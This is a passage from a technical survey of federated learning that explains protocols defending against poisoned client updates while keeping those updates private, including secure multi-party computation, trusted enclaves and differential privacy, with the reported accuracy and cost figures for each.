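In these protocols, the server usually sets the condition and announces it, so both honest clients and attackers can check in advance whether an update will pass. Zero-knowledge proofs guarantee that an accepted update meets the condition, but they don't make the condition better at excluding harmful updates. Raynal and Troncoso's argument about attackers who stay just inside a limit therefore applies to hidden updates as well.

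A public condition may also exclude honest clients. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that every honest client's update passes, and argue that a client whose update fails has no reason to take part. This assumption makes their guarantee easy to state, but it leaves out honest clients with unusual data.

Choosing a good condition also takes data. If the server derives the condition from a public dataset, that dataset must resemble the clients' own data, as in FLTrust. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, criticise ACORN and EIFFeL for treating the previous round's aggregate as the trusted reference, because the clients' current updates may look quite different from it. Krum and the median avoid this problem by comparing the current updates with one another, but a client can't make that comparison in a proof about its own update alone.

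### Testing updates on other clients' data

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for public data by testing each update on examples from other clients. Every client splits its update and a small random sample of its training data into secret shares and sends them to a committee, which can be made up of several servers or selected clients. The committee runs the tests on the shares using multi-party computation, without seeing the updates, the data or the individual scores.

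Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious. For each update, the committee picks 21 clients at random and measures how much the update raises or lowers the model's accuracy on each client's sample. It drops the five highest and five lowest scores and averages the other 11. On average, about two of the 21 clients are malicious, so trimming usually removes their false scores. If six or more are malicious, some false scores can remain in the average. The committee keeps the 90 updates with the best averages, if they also pass a length check based on that round's median length.

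Choi and colleagues compared this with four public conditions, two on length and two that compare an update with a reference. Against simple attacks, such as reversing the update or mislabelling the data, all the methods did about equally well. The differences appeared when the attacker knew the defence and adapted to it. With 10% malicious clients, the accuracy after 500 rounds was:

| Task | SLVR | Best public condition | Limit based on the median length |
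|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.4% | 96.5% | 88.3% |
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 83.0% | 79.8% | 70.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 83.6% | 43.1% | 19.8% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 73.3% | 29.1% | 21.8% |

The comparison was, if anything, unfair to SLVR, because Choi and colleagues let malicious clients set their scores directly, giving the maximum to fellow attackers and the minimum to everyone else. A real attacker would need to find data that produced those scores.

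Shejwalkar and colleagues found that clipping was enough, but they considered it unrealistic for 10% of clients to be malicious when the clients are phones. The poor results for length limits therefore don't contradict their finding. Choi and colleagues' figures are more relevant to small groups of organisations, where one attacker can be 10% of the clients.

In another test, 100 clients began with handwritten digits. Every 100 or 250 rounds, either 20 of them switched to photographs of house numbers or 20 new clients with such photographs joined. The methods that relied on a fixed public dataset of handwritten digits adapted badly, and both length limits rejected the new updates because they were much longer than the old ones. SLVR accepted them and kept improving because its test data changed along with the clients.

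However, Choi and colleagues switched off SLVR's own length check for this test. That check also uses the median length, so it might well have rejected the same updates. They rely on the check in early rounds because accuracy alone is not yet a stable sign of an attack. Their results therefore don't establish that one configuration can both withstand attackers and adapt to new data.

SLVR is also slow. Choi and colleagues timed it with 10 and 20 clients and validation sets of ten examples, simulating all the committee members on one laptop. With 20 clients and wide-area network delays, the accuracy test took about three minutes per round for a small digit-reading network and 58 minutes for ResNet-18, a larger image network. The length check for ResNet-18 took another 14 minutes unless it ran in parallel with the accuracy test. The committee tests 100 pairs of an update and a validation set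 when there are 20 clients, and would have to test 2,100 if there were 100.

SLVR's committee needs an honest majority, and a privacy failure would expose more than in the other protocols. In RoFL or ACORN, such a failure exposes updates, from which an attacker may or may not reconstruct the data. In SLVR, clients also hand over shares of their training records. In the three-party version that Choi and colleagues timed, any two members who combined their shares could read those records directly.

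## Running the filter where no single party sees the updates

Multi-party computation can run rules such as Krum and the median, which compare the clients' updates with one another. The clients split their updates into secret shares, and the parties that hold the shares run the rule together. SLVR's committee tests accuracy in the same way, but that requires running a neural network on shares, which takes far more computation than comparing updates.

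When no single party sees the updates, clients do not have to trust one server. Depending on the design, they must instead trust that separate servers will not collude, that enough of the other clients are honest, or that a processor keeps the data inside it confidential.

### Two servers measure a distance

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) uses two honest-but-curious servers. Server 1 publishes the model and server 2 runs the filter.

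Take the first two clients from the masking example, with updates of 5 and 7 and arithmetic modulo 100. Each client splits its update into two random-looking shares that add up to it:

client 1 sends 62 to server 1 and 43 to server 2 (together 105, which becomes 5)

client 2 sends 18 to server 1 and 89 to server 2 (together 107, which becomes 7)

To find how far apart the updates are, each server first subtracts one of its shares from the other. Server 1 gets 18 − 62 = −44, which becomes 56, and server 2 gets 89 − 43 = 46. The results are shares of the difference, because 56 + 46 = 102, which becomes 2.

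Krum needs the square of this difference, but the servers cannot get it by squaring their own shares and adding the results. That would give 56² + 46² = 5,252, which becomes 52 instead of 4. Instead, they use Donald Beaver's 1991 method, which relies on random numbers prepared in advance. Suppose the servers already hold shares of a random number, 13, and of its square, 169, which becomes 69. Server 1 holds 70 and 25, and server 2 holds 43 and 44, so neither knows the random number.

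Each server subtracts its share of the 13 from its share of the difference. They get 86 and 3, tell each other these results, and add them up to 89, which is the same as −11. This is the difference minus the random number, so it reveals nothing about the difference. The servers can now use

2² = (−11 + 13)² = (−11)² + 2 × (−11) × 13 + 13²

Both servers know −11 and hold shares of 13 and its square, so each can compute a share of the answer. Server 1 gets 6 and server 2 gets 98. Server 1 sends its share to server 2, which adds the two to get 104, or 4 modulo 100.

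For a real update, the servers square the difference for every entry and add up the squares before they reveal anything. Server 2 therefore learns one squared distance for each pair of clients. The rest of the protocol takes three steps:

1. Server 2 runs Krum, Multi-Krum or another distance-based rule on the list of distances. The result is a weight for each client, such as 1 for a client it keeps and 0 for one it rejects.
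2. Server 2 splits the weights into shares and gives server 1 its half. The servers multiply each weight by the matching update, using Beaver's method again, and add up the results.
3. Server 2 sends its share of the total to server 1, which reconstructs the aggregate and publishes the new model.

Server 1 learns the aggregate but neither the distances nor the list of rejected clients. Server 2 learns both of these, but no update.

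The aggregate is the same as the rule would produce on unprotected updates, so the protocol has the rule's strengths and weaknesses. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi therefore measured only the overhead, using five clients and a network with 1.2 million parameters. Each client uploads two shares instead of one update, which at most doubles its upload. A client can drop out without disrupting the protocol, because it shares no masks with the others. The robust version took moderately longer than ordinary training. But five clients form only ten pairs, while 1,000 would form 499,500, and the timing assumes the servers have already prepared their random numbers.

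### What the distances give away

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi argue that the distances between updates are almost harmless to reveal. Shifting or rotating all the updates in the same way would leave these distances unchanged, so server 2 cannot work out any update from them as long as it acts alone. It still learns which hospitals have similar patients and which one stands out.

Two colluding clients change this. Suppose one sends all zeros and the other sends (1, 0), while an honest client sends (3, 4). Server 2 learns that the honest update's squared distance is 25 from the first and 2² + 4² = 20 from the second. If the honest client's first entry is a, the gap between these squared distances is 2a − 1. Here the gap is 5, so a is 3. The same two clients expose this entry for every honest client in the round, and each further colluding client can expose one more entry.

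The paper's threat model allows a server to collude with malicious clients, but the paper also describes the two servers as having no incentive to do so. Only the second assumption rules out this attack.

An appendix describes a version with a third server, which receives no shares of the updates but supplies random numbers and helps the other two compare hidden values. The servers can then sort the distances without seeing them, and they learn only the output of Multi-Krum. This version requires a third party that does not collude, and it increases traffic between the servers.

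### Servers that do not know whom they rejected

*FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider, 2026) hides the filter's decisions using only two servers, without doubling the client's upload. The client sends the first server a short random seed, which the server expands into a string as long as the update. The client sends the second server the update masked with the same string. For a model with 100,000 parameters, the client uploads 0.4 megabytes, almost exactly as much as without protection.

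The filter uses the Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two updates differ. For each client, the servers add up its distances to all the others, and they reject clients whose total lies more than two standard deviations from the mean. The result is a string with one bit for each client, which the servers hold as shares and use to add up the accepted updates. Nobody reconstructs the string, so neither server learns which clients were rejected or how many. The servers then add noise to the aggregate, as the next section describes.

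Comparing bits on shares is efficient, but the number of differing bits is a crude measure of distance. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so these consecutive numbers differ in all four bits, while 0 and 8 differ in only one.

The limit of two standard deviations is a bigger problem. Suppose eight honest clients each have a total distance of 100 and two attackers each have 200. The mean is 120 and the standard deviation is 40, so the filter accepts everything up to 200, including both attackers. It would still accept them if they were farther away, because the standard deviation grows in proportion. If at least 20% of the clients are malicious and have the same total, the filter never rejects them.

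Chandran and colleagues tested exactly 20%, with four attacks on two datasets. FLiPD beat a plain average in only two of the eight cases. When attackers mislabelled handwritten digits, the model reached 68.8% accuracy with FLiPD, 77.2% with a plain average and 84.4% with FLTrust. FLiPD also lost about a point on digits without any attack, so the filter does not account for the whole gap. They ran the algorithm without the cryptography, which should not affect accuracy.

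Most of the communication is between the servers. With 100 clients, they exchange 7 gigabytes per round for a model with 100,000 parameters and 35 gigabytes for one with 500,000, though they can send nearly two thirds of this data before the round starts. It is unclear how the traffic would scale to thousands of clients. According to the paper's analysis, the filter's traffic grows with the square of the number of clients, but the reported total only doubles between 50 and 100 clients.

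ELSA (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) also uses two servers, which check each update against a limit. Its clients supply the prepared random numbers, which saves the servers work but makes the clients send more. In Chandran and colleagues' comparison, an ELSA client uploads 51.6 megabytes for 100,000 parameters, and the servers exchange 9 gigabytes for 100 clients. ELSA uses this much communication partly to protect privacy even if one server is malicious, a problem discussed in a later section.

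*ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses two servers, one that holds a decryption key and another that adds up the encrypted updates without being able to read them. The encryption scheme allows addition but not the multiplications that FLTrust needs, so each client calculates its own trust score. The client multiplies its update by the resulting weight, encrypts the product and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the weight is correct. The adding server leaves out clients whose proofs fail. The server with the key decrypts only the weighted sum and the total of the trust scores, so neither server sees the weight given to any accepted client.

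A round took 38 seconds for a model with 19,000 parameters, compared with more than 120 seconds for RoFL and 3,224 seconds for a version whose encryption also allows multiplication. The time grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. With just two clients and 304,000 parameters, a round took 166 seconds, and each client uploaded 128 megabytes.

The proving time is hard to believe. At the largest size, the client spent 76 seconds encrypting and only 8 seconds proving. The proof is supposed to show, among other things, that the client encrypted the right numbers, and proving a calculation normally takes far longer than doing it. The timed proof may not have covered the encryption. If so, a client could prove a good score for one update and encrypt a different one.

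### Who would notice if two servers colluded?

In all these two-server designs, the servers can read every update if they pool their shares or if one gives its ciphertexts to the holder of the key. No client could notice, because the clients would still receive the same messages.

Any check therefore has to come from outside the protocol. Chandran and colleagues point to legal, contractual and reputational constraints, and Fan and colleagues add regulation and audits. An auditor with access to both servers could look for suspicious transfers, but someone who copies the shares to a disk may leave no trace.

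Much depends on who runs the servers. Fan and colleagues give "different organizations or divisions within a company" as examples of operators that distrust each other. Two divisions answer to the same management, which can order both to hand over their data, so splitting the servers between them offers little more protection than trusting the company alone. Ten hospitals could do better by running one server themselves and having a regulator or a patients' organisation run the other. A phone company would need an outside partner that is willing to handle gigabytes of traffic every round and whose reputation doesn't depend on pleasing the company.

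### Shares spread among the clients

*RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) rejects the two-server assumption as too fragile in practice. Its protocol needs only one server because the clients hold the shares.

BREA, which So, Güler and Avestimehr published in 2020, had already done this with Multi-Krum. Each client sends a share of its update to every other client. The clients use these to calculate shares of the distances between updates. The server combines those shares to get the distances, chooses which updates to keep and tells the clients. The clients then add up their shares of the chosen updates, and the server reconstructs the sum. The server learns every distance, like server 2 in the protocol by He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, and it also learns the aggregate.

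BREA uses a lot of bandwidth because each share is as long as the update. With 2,000 clients, each client sends about 2,000 times as much data as it would without protection.

RFLPA reduces this with packed secret sharing, which hides several numbers at different points of the same curve, instead of one number per curve as in the method described earlier. Mai and colleagues pack one number for every ten clients, so each share is a tenth as long as the update with 100 clients and a two-hundredth as long with 2,000. In both cases, all the shares together are about ten times the length of the update. For a model with 1.6 million parameters, each client transfers about 82.5 megabytes per round, however many clients take part. In their tests, BREA needs more than four times as much, and with 2,000 clients RFLPA reduces traffic by 99.3%. It also cuts computing time by more than 80% for both clients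 and server.

Packing several numbers into each curve means fewer clients need to collude to learn something about an update. With 100 clients and the settings in these tests, any 41 clients can reconstruct an update, while groups of up to 31 learn nothing from their shares. If each curve hid only one number, groups of up to 40 would learn nothing.

RFLPA uses FLTrust's rule, with a trusted dataset of, say, 200 examples. The server sends its own update to the clients. Each client scales its update to the same length and shares it, and the clients then calculate shares of the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) between each update and the server's. Packing creates a leak because the dot product comes out in pieces. Mai and colleagues give the example of (2, −1, 4, 5, 6, 3) and (1, 2, 0, 3, −2, 1), with two entries to a curve. The server would get 0, 15 and −9, and could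 learn much more about the client's entries from these than from their total, 6. The clients therefore share the pieces again and add them up before the server sees anything.

The server learns the aggregate and each client's trust score. A malicious server could send out a reference update with a single non-zero entry, and the dot products would then reveal that entry of every client's scaled update. The security proof does not rule out this attack, because it allows the server to learn the trust scores.

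In the main tests, RFLPA kept almost all its accuracy when 30% of clients were malicious, whether they sent large random numbers or mislabelled their data.

| Task | Plain average, no attack | Plain average, random numbers | BREA, random numbers | RFLPA, random numbers | RFLPA, false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98% | 32% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 88% | 45% | 81% | 82% | 82% |
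| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 76% | 13% | 68% | 69% | 69% |

The random numbers had a standard deviation of 200, so any sensible filter would have caught them. An attacker who knew the rule and adapted to it would be a harder test.

Both protocols require trust in enough of the clients instead of trust in the server. The cryptography also limits the disruption that malicious share-holders can cause. With the settings above and all 100 clients responding, the server can correct up to 29 false shares when it reconstructs the aggregate.

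Members of a small group of organisations know one another and can judge whether 41 out of 100 would conspire, but nobody can judge this for a random selection of phones. As with secure aggregation, a server that can invent clients can collect enough shares to read everything. RFLPA relies on a trusted third party to distribute the clients' signing keys, and that party would have to keep fake clients out. Fan and colleagues consider it harder to stop the server from posing as a client, in single-server encryption schemes where the clients hold the key, than to stop two servers from colluding. They are probably right for an open service with millions of phones, but hospitals can check one another's keys in person.

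### One server with a sealed processor

A third approach uses a single server that processes the updates unencrypted, but only inside a protected part of its processor called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. The processor also signs an attestation containing a fingerprint of the program running inside. A client compares this fingerprint with that of the published code. If they match, the client encrypts its update so that only the enclave can read it.

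The program can then run any rule, including the median, on ordinary numbers at close to normal speed. It needs no special arithmetic for comparisons, and it can release the aggregate without revealing distances, scores or which clients it rejected.

Google described a system of this kind in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024). Devices encrypt their data before uploading it, and the system releases the keys only to attested programs that a policy allows. In 2025 Google reported using it to discover new words that people type on the Gboard keyboard. The same arrangement could run a filter, although filtering updates is a harder task than counting words.

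Outsiders can check more here than with two servers. Anyone with the skill can read the published code, build it and confirm that the fingerprint matches. But they can't inspect the processor, so they have to trust its manufacturer and trust that the keys that sign attestations are secret.

Researchers broke that secrecy in *TEE.fail* (2025) by placing a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory and observing the encrypted data passing between them. The encryption always turned the same content at the same address into the same ciphertext, which let them recognise values and extract signing keys. An attacker with such a key can forge an attestation and trick clients into sending their updates to a program that keeps copies. Other attacks on enclaves infer secrets from timing or memory access patterns, without physical access to the hardware.

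The manufacturers exclude physical attacks like this one from their guarantees because they require access to the machine. That is reasonable if the feared attacker is a remote hacker. In federated learning, however, clients often want protection from the company that runs the server, whose staff may be able to open the machine. The company could rent machines in another firm's data centre, but clients would then have to trust the two firms not to collude.

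### When most clients are malicious

*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) requires neither an honest majority of clients nor trusted data, but this means that clients can no longer all share one model.

MUDGUARD uses at least three servers, of which fewer than half may be malicious. Each client sends them secret shares of the signs of its update, one bit for each parameter. The servers calculate how often each pair of clients' signs differ and give every client a profile listing its similarity to all the others. They then group clients with similar profiles.

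MUDGUARD adds up the updates in each group separately and returns each total to that group's members, so the attackers mostly poison their own model. It does this without trying to decide which group is honest. A server that trusted the majority would keep the largest group, which may well consist of attackers if 60 of 100 clients are malicious. Clients can also check the total against hashes of the updates, so a malicious server cannot mix two groups without being detected.

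MUDGUARD's main test used handwritten digits and seven attacks, including a backdoor designed to evade its grouping. With 60 malicious clients out of 100, honest clients' models reached 95.2% to 97.9% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for a model trained by the honest clients alone. With 90 malicious clients, the range was 93.7% to 97.1%, and the most successful backdoor worked on 9.3% of its targets.

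One round of training ResNet-18, the larger image network mentioned earlier, took 48 seconds and 5.9 gigabytes of traffic with protection, and 24 seconds and 0.76 gigabytes without it. Before Wang and colleagues reduced the updates to signs, a protected round took 95 seconds and 16.3 gigabytes.

This result suits hospitals that each want a good model for their own use, but not a company that has to ship one keyboard model to everybody, because it still doesn't know which group's model to ship. The company could test the models on trusted data, but if it had that data, it could just use FLTrust instead.

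The grouping also affects privacy, because the servers tell every client which clients are close to one another. If an honest client is placed in a group of attackers, they can subtract their own updates from the group's total and recover the signs of the honest client's update. Wang and colleagues found that such mistakes happen mainly early in training, before honest and malicious updates have diverged, and they add noise to limit the damage. A malicious client can also behave honestly for a while to join the honest group and study its totals.

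### How much may a filter reveal?

A filter usually reveals more than the sum of the updates, and Hou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PriRoAgg*, propose a limit on how much more. They call it aggregated privacy. The protocol's designer chooses a function φ that applies to one update at a time. The server and any clients that collude with it may then learn only

φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ)

If φ leaves each update unchanged, this is ordinary secure aggregation. If φ also returns the sign of every entry, the server learns how many clients' updates would raise each parameter, but not which clients sent them. BREA violates the limit because it reveals distances between named clients' updates, and such a distance is not a sum of this kind. EIFFeL and RoFL also violate it because they reveal whether each client's update passed the test.

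| Protocol | Parties that must not collude | What a party learns about single clients | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, two servers | The two servers, and in practice server 2 with clients | All distances and who was rejected | Upload at most doubles |
| FLiPD | The two servers | Nothing beyond the noisy aggregate | 0.4 MB per client and 7 GB between servers, for 100 clients and 100,000 parameters |
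| ByzSFL | The two servers | Who sent an invalid proof | 38 seconds per round for 19,000 parameters |
| BREA | The server and a set share of the clients | All distances and who was rejected | More than four times RFLPA's traffic |
| RFLPA | The server and about 30% of the clients | Every client's trust score | 82.5 MB per client for 1.6 million parameters |
| MUDGUARD | Half or more of the servers | Which clients have similar updates | Twice the time and eight times the traffic of unprotected training |
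| PriRoAgg | The server and more than 30% of the clients | Who sent an invalid proof | Timed mainly with 10 clients and 1,000 parameters |

PriRoAgg's server also learns which clients' proofs fail. This is less intrusive than in EIFFeL, where an honest client with unusual data may fail the test. In PriRoAgg, the proof shows only that a client calculated φ correctly, so every client that follows the protocol passes.

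Hou and colleagues built two filters that stay within the limit. Both spread shares among the clients, as BREA does. The first, meant for backdoors, counts the signs of the clients' updates for each parameter. If too few clients agree on the direction, the server reverses the total for that parameter. The second is one step of the method described earlier for approximating the geometric median, starting from zero. Each client divides its update by the update's length, and the server divides the sum of the results by the sum of 1/length. For updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50, this gives 5 / 4.04 = 1.24, much closer to the honest clients' updates than the mean of 10.8. The proof prevents an attacker from lying about its weight, which was possible in the earlier version.

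An attacker can still follow the protocol and choose an update that gets a large weight. If the fifth client sends 0.001 instead of 50, its weight is 1,000 and the result falls to 5 / 1,004, or about 0.005. Training would almost stop, so the protocol also needs a cap on the weights.

Aggregated privacy allows a filter to reveal only aggregates, but it does not limit how much those aggregates reveal about individual clients. If all ten clients have a positive sign for some parameter, the server can infer every client's sign from the count of ten. This will happen often in a group that small, especially if the clients' data are similar.

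In the tests, 10 clients trained on photographs of clothing and 40 on CIFAR-10, and 10% to 30% of them were malicious. On CIFAR-10, the geometric-median version kept accuracy between 78.6% and 79.5% under six attacks, compared with 79.5% without an attack. The sign-counting version cut the success rate of two backdoors from about 62% to 13% or less, and lowered accuracy on normal images by less than one percentage point. On the clothing images, it cut a backdoor's success rate from 94.4% to zero.

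The comparison with BREA's rule is less convincing. Hou and colleagues report that Multi-Krum reached only 13% to 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under every attack, even when the attackers just added random noise. Mai and colleagues tested BREA, which uses the same rule, on the same dataset and report 65% to 70% with up to 30% attackers. The two teams used different attacks and settings, but a gap this large suggests that Multi-Krum was badly tuned in one of the comparisons. Hou and colleagues also gave all clients similar data unless they stated otherwise. This favours counting signs, because honest clients then tend to agree on the direction, whereas a hospital with unusual patients would often be outvoted.

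## Noise that hides people and noise that hides attackers

A protocol that reveals only aggregates can still reveal an individual client's data. For example, if the aggregate shows that ten out of ten clients sent a positive sign, then every client's sign is known. Differential privacy limits this leak by adding random noise, so that the published result would have been almost as likely if any one participant's data had been different.

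A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one participant's data, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. Suppose that someone studying the finished model would have a 10% chance of concluding that a certain patient has diabetes if another person's record had replaced the patient's in the training data. Using the patient's own record can raise that chance to at most 16.5%, plus δ, which is usually tiny, such as one in a million. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

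Papers differ on whether a "participant" is a single record or a whole client. The owner of a phone needs the guarantee to cover everything on the phone, while a hospital may only want it to cover each patient.

The usual method is to clip the updates and add Gaussian noise to every entry of the result, with standard deviation

s = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

The sensitivity Δ is the largest change that one participant can make to the result. If updates have a length of at most 1, replacing one with another changes their sum by at most 2, so Δ is 2. For ε = 0.5 and δ of one in a million, every entry of the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 21.2 for one round. Each further round reveals a little more about the participants, so the ε for the whole training run grows unless every round gets more noise.

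### Who adds the noise

In central differential privacy, the server adds noise only once, to the sum of the clients' updates. With 1,000 clients, the noise in the average is then 21.2 / 1,000, or about 0.021 per entry. This protects clients from anyone who sees the model, but not from the server, which sees the updates before adding the noise.

In local differential privacy, each client adds noise to its update before sending it. Each update needs the full noise of 21.2 because the server sees it individually. Independent noise partly cancels, so the average of 1,000 updates has noise of 21.2 / √1,000, or about 0.67. That is 32 times as much as in the central version.

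Clients can also produce the noise jointly. Each adds noise of only 0.67 to its update, and secure aggregation hides the updates until they have been summed, when the total noise is 21.2. When two servers hold shares of the updates, as in FLiPD, each can add its own noise, so some noise remains even if one server reveals what it added.

| Who adds the noise | Noise per entry in the average of 1,000 updates | Whom the clients have to trust |
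|---|---|---|
| The server | 0.021 | The server |
| Each client, enough to protect itself | 0.67 | Nobody |
| All clients jointly, under secure aggregation | 0.021 | Enough other clients to add their share and keep it secret |

### Ten units of noise on one unit of update

Local noise requires the least trust, but it interferes with robust aggregation rules, which identify attackers by how far their updates are from those of other clients. Even noise far too weak for ε = 0.5 has this effect. With a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry and a million entries, the noise has a length of about √1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10, while the clipped update has a length of at most 1.

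Suppose the honest updates would have been identical without noise. Random vectors with so many entries are almost at right angles to each other, so any two noisy updates are about √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 apart. An attacker that adds no noise can send a vector 9 away from the true update. Its distance to each noisy update is about √(9² + 10²) = 13.5, which is less than the distance between two honest updates, so Krum would choose the attacker's vector.

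The median and the trimmed mean are computed one entry at a time, but the attacker can spread its 9 units evenly across the entries, shifting each by 0.009. That is less than one standard deviation of the noise, so no entry looks unusual. The server can't enforce the length limit of 1 either, because honest clients now send vectors about 10 long.

### How large a batch would have to be

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, worked out when the existing proofs for robust rules still hold under this noise. In SGD (stochastic gradient descent), each client computes its gradient on a random batch of examples. They assume that the server is honest-but-curious, that each client adds enough noise to protect any single example in its batch for one round, and that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

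The proofs require the honest gradients to vary little compared with the length of the true gradient, g. With noise, this condition becomes

√(V + 8dC² ln(1.25/δ) / (ε²b²)) / ‖g‖ ≤ k

Here V is the variance of the honest gradients before the noise, d is the number of parameters, C is the maximum length of a gradient and b is the batch size. The constant k depends on the rule and on how many clients are malicious. Without the privacy noise, the square root would contain only V. The noise term grows with d, and clients can offset it only with larger batches.

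Guerraoui and colleagues' main example is minimum-diameter averaging, which keeps the n − f updates that lie closest together and averages them. For this rule, either the batch size must grow with √d or the share of malicious clients must shrink. They conclude that for ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million parameters, clients would need batches of more than 5,000 examples, which they call clearly impractical.

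That figure leaves out the constants, which make the requirement much stricter. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a batch of 5,000 satisfies the condition only if at most 1.6% of the clients are malicious. Tolerating 10% would require a batch of about 34,000.

They also trained a 69-parameter model to recognise phishing, using 11 clients, five of them malicious. At a batch size of 10, the noise alone disrupted training. At 50, the model withstood either the noise or the attack, but did noticeably worse with both. At 500, it withstood both together.

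These results don't prove that privacy and robustness are incompatible, because a rule may still succeed when the sufficient condition used in the proofs fails. Guerraoui and colleagues describe the conflict as a practical antagonism, not a strict impossibility.

### A lower limit for every method

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, asked what the best conceivable method could achieve. They consider n clients with m examples each. Up to f of the clients are malicious, which must be fewer than half, and the server is honest-but-curious. The guarantee covers each example over the whole of training, and clients communicate only with the server. The error is the amount by which the model's loss on the honest clients' data exceeds the lowest possible loss. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that on some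 data this error is at least

d / (ε²nm²) + (f/n) × 1 / (ε²m²) + (f/n) × G²

The term d / (ε²nm²) is the error due to privacy alone, and it remains when every client is honest. Malicious clients alone cause the term with G², where G measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. This second error arises because an unusual honest client is hard to tell from an attacker, and weakening privacy does not reduce it.

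The middle term is the extra error from combining privacy with robustness to poisoning. It is smaller than the error from privacy alone by a factor of d/f, which is 100,000 with a million parameters and ten malicious clients. The two defences can therefore be combined, but the bound sets a minimum error for given values of ε and m. Clients with ten times as much data can reduce both privacy terms a hundredfold.

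The proof uses a very simple learning task, estimating an average. It requires a tiny ε, below about 0.007 for 100 clients with 1,000 examples each. Allouah and colleagues note that a different proof technique would remove this restriction but give a slightly weaker bound. The result also doesn't apply when the server is trusted, and they cite work showing that privacy and robustness reinforce each other in that case.

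To show that the limit is achievable, they designed a rule that measures spread in a single direction instead of total distance. The server finds the direction in which each group of n − f updates varies most, then averages the group for which this variation is smallest.

This helps because the noise in the earlier example, though of length 10, is spread over a million dimensions. Even along the direction in which 90 honest updates vary most, their standard deviation is only about 1. If ten attackers all send the same vector 9 away from the true update, the standard deviation in the direction of that shift rises to 2.7, so the server gets the smallest spread by leaving the attackers out. For the median, the proof has an extra factor of d in the middle term, which would make the error from combining the two defences f times the error from privacy instead of a tiny fraction of it.

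The rule matches the lower limit up to a logarithmic factor when the loss has a single, well-shaped minimum. But it is far too slow to use, because if ten of 100 clients were malicious, the server would have to examine about 17 trillion groups.

### Noise that cancels between clients

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) replaced this search with a much faster one. The server repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and reduces the weight of the clients farthest out along it. The method, CafCor, also lets clients share secrets with one another, which the 2023 bound does not allow for.

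As with the masks in secure aggregation, each pair of clients uses a shared seed to add noise that cancels in the sum, and each client may add a little independent noise as well. The server can still inspect every noisy update, while much of the noise disappears from the average. Some of it remains because malicious clients may leave out their half. The error therefore grows with the number of malicious clients:

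local noise: d / (nε²)

CafCor: (f + 1) × d / (n²ε²)

central noise: d / (n²ε²)

These formulas leave out constants, logarithms and error from differences between clients. The privacy parameter ε applies here to a client's whole dataset. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, CafCor's error is about a ninth of the error with local noise and 11 times the error with central noise. This holds even if all the malicious clients reveal their seeds to the server. If the server used the trimmed mean instead, the proven bound would be ten times the one for local noise.

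In tests with 100 clients, five of them malicious, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on images of handwritten digits and 72% on images of clothing. Plain averaging with a trusted server and no attackers was equally accurate, while training with local noise barely exceeded 30%. When the malicious clients also colluded with the server, CafCor's accuracy on digits fell by 8%.

However, ε was between 26 and 40 in these tests. Even at the lowest value, 26.4, e^ε is about 290 billion, so the inequality guarantees almost no privacy. The tests show that CafCor performs much better than its rivals with this much noise, but they don't show that it can train an accurate model with strong privacy.

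Many earlier proofs assume that gradients never exceed a fixed length, which is false even for simple losses. In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) prove a bound without this assumption for clients that add their own noise. They call the bound essentially tight, but its joint term for privacy and robustness grows with the number of parameters, unlike the joint term in the 2023 bound. With 90 honest clients, ten malicious clients and a constant of 1 for the robust rule, the joint term would be about three times the term for privacy alone.

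The bounds so far mostly concern the training data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. When some clients are malicious, adding noise widens this gap if privacy is weak. Once there is enough noise that attackers can't tell whether a particular record was used, adding more narrows the gap, but the noise still makes the training data harder to fit.

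With a trusted server, combining the two is much cheaper. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, proved a lower limit in which the privacy term is proportional to

(1 + f/n) × d / (ε²(n − f)²)

and gave a method that matches it for losses with a single, well-shaped minimum. If 10% of the clients are malicious, this term is only about 36% larger than if all of them were honest. The large penalty therefore comes from the distrust of the server, which forces clients to add their noise before the filter runs.

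### When the guarantee also binds attackers

Differential privacy can also help the defender, because a limit on how much any client's data can change the result also applies to an attacker's data. Ignoring δ, changing one client's data multiplies the probability of any event by at most e^ε, so changing the data of k clients multiplies it by at most e^(kε).

With ε = 0.5, four attackers can multiply the probability of an event, such as the finished model containing a certain backdoor, by at most e², about 7.4, and ten attackers by at most e⁵, about 148. If honest training would produce the backdoor with probability 0.1%, four attackers can raise that to at most 0.74% and ten to at most 14.8%. With 14 attackers, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

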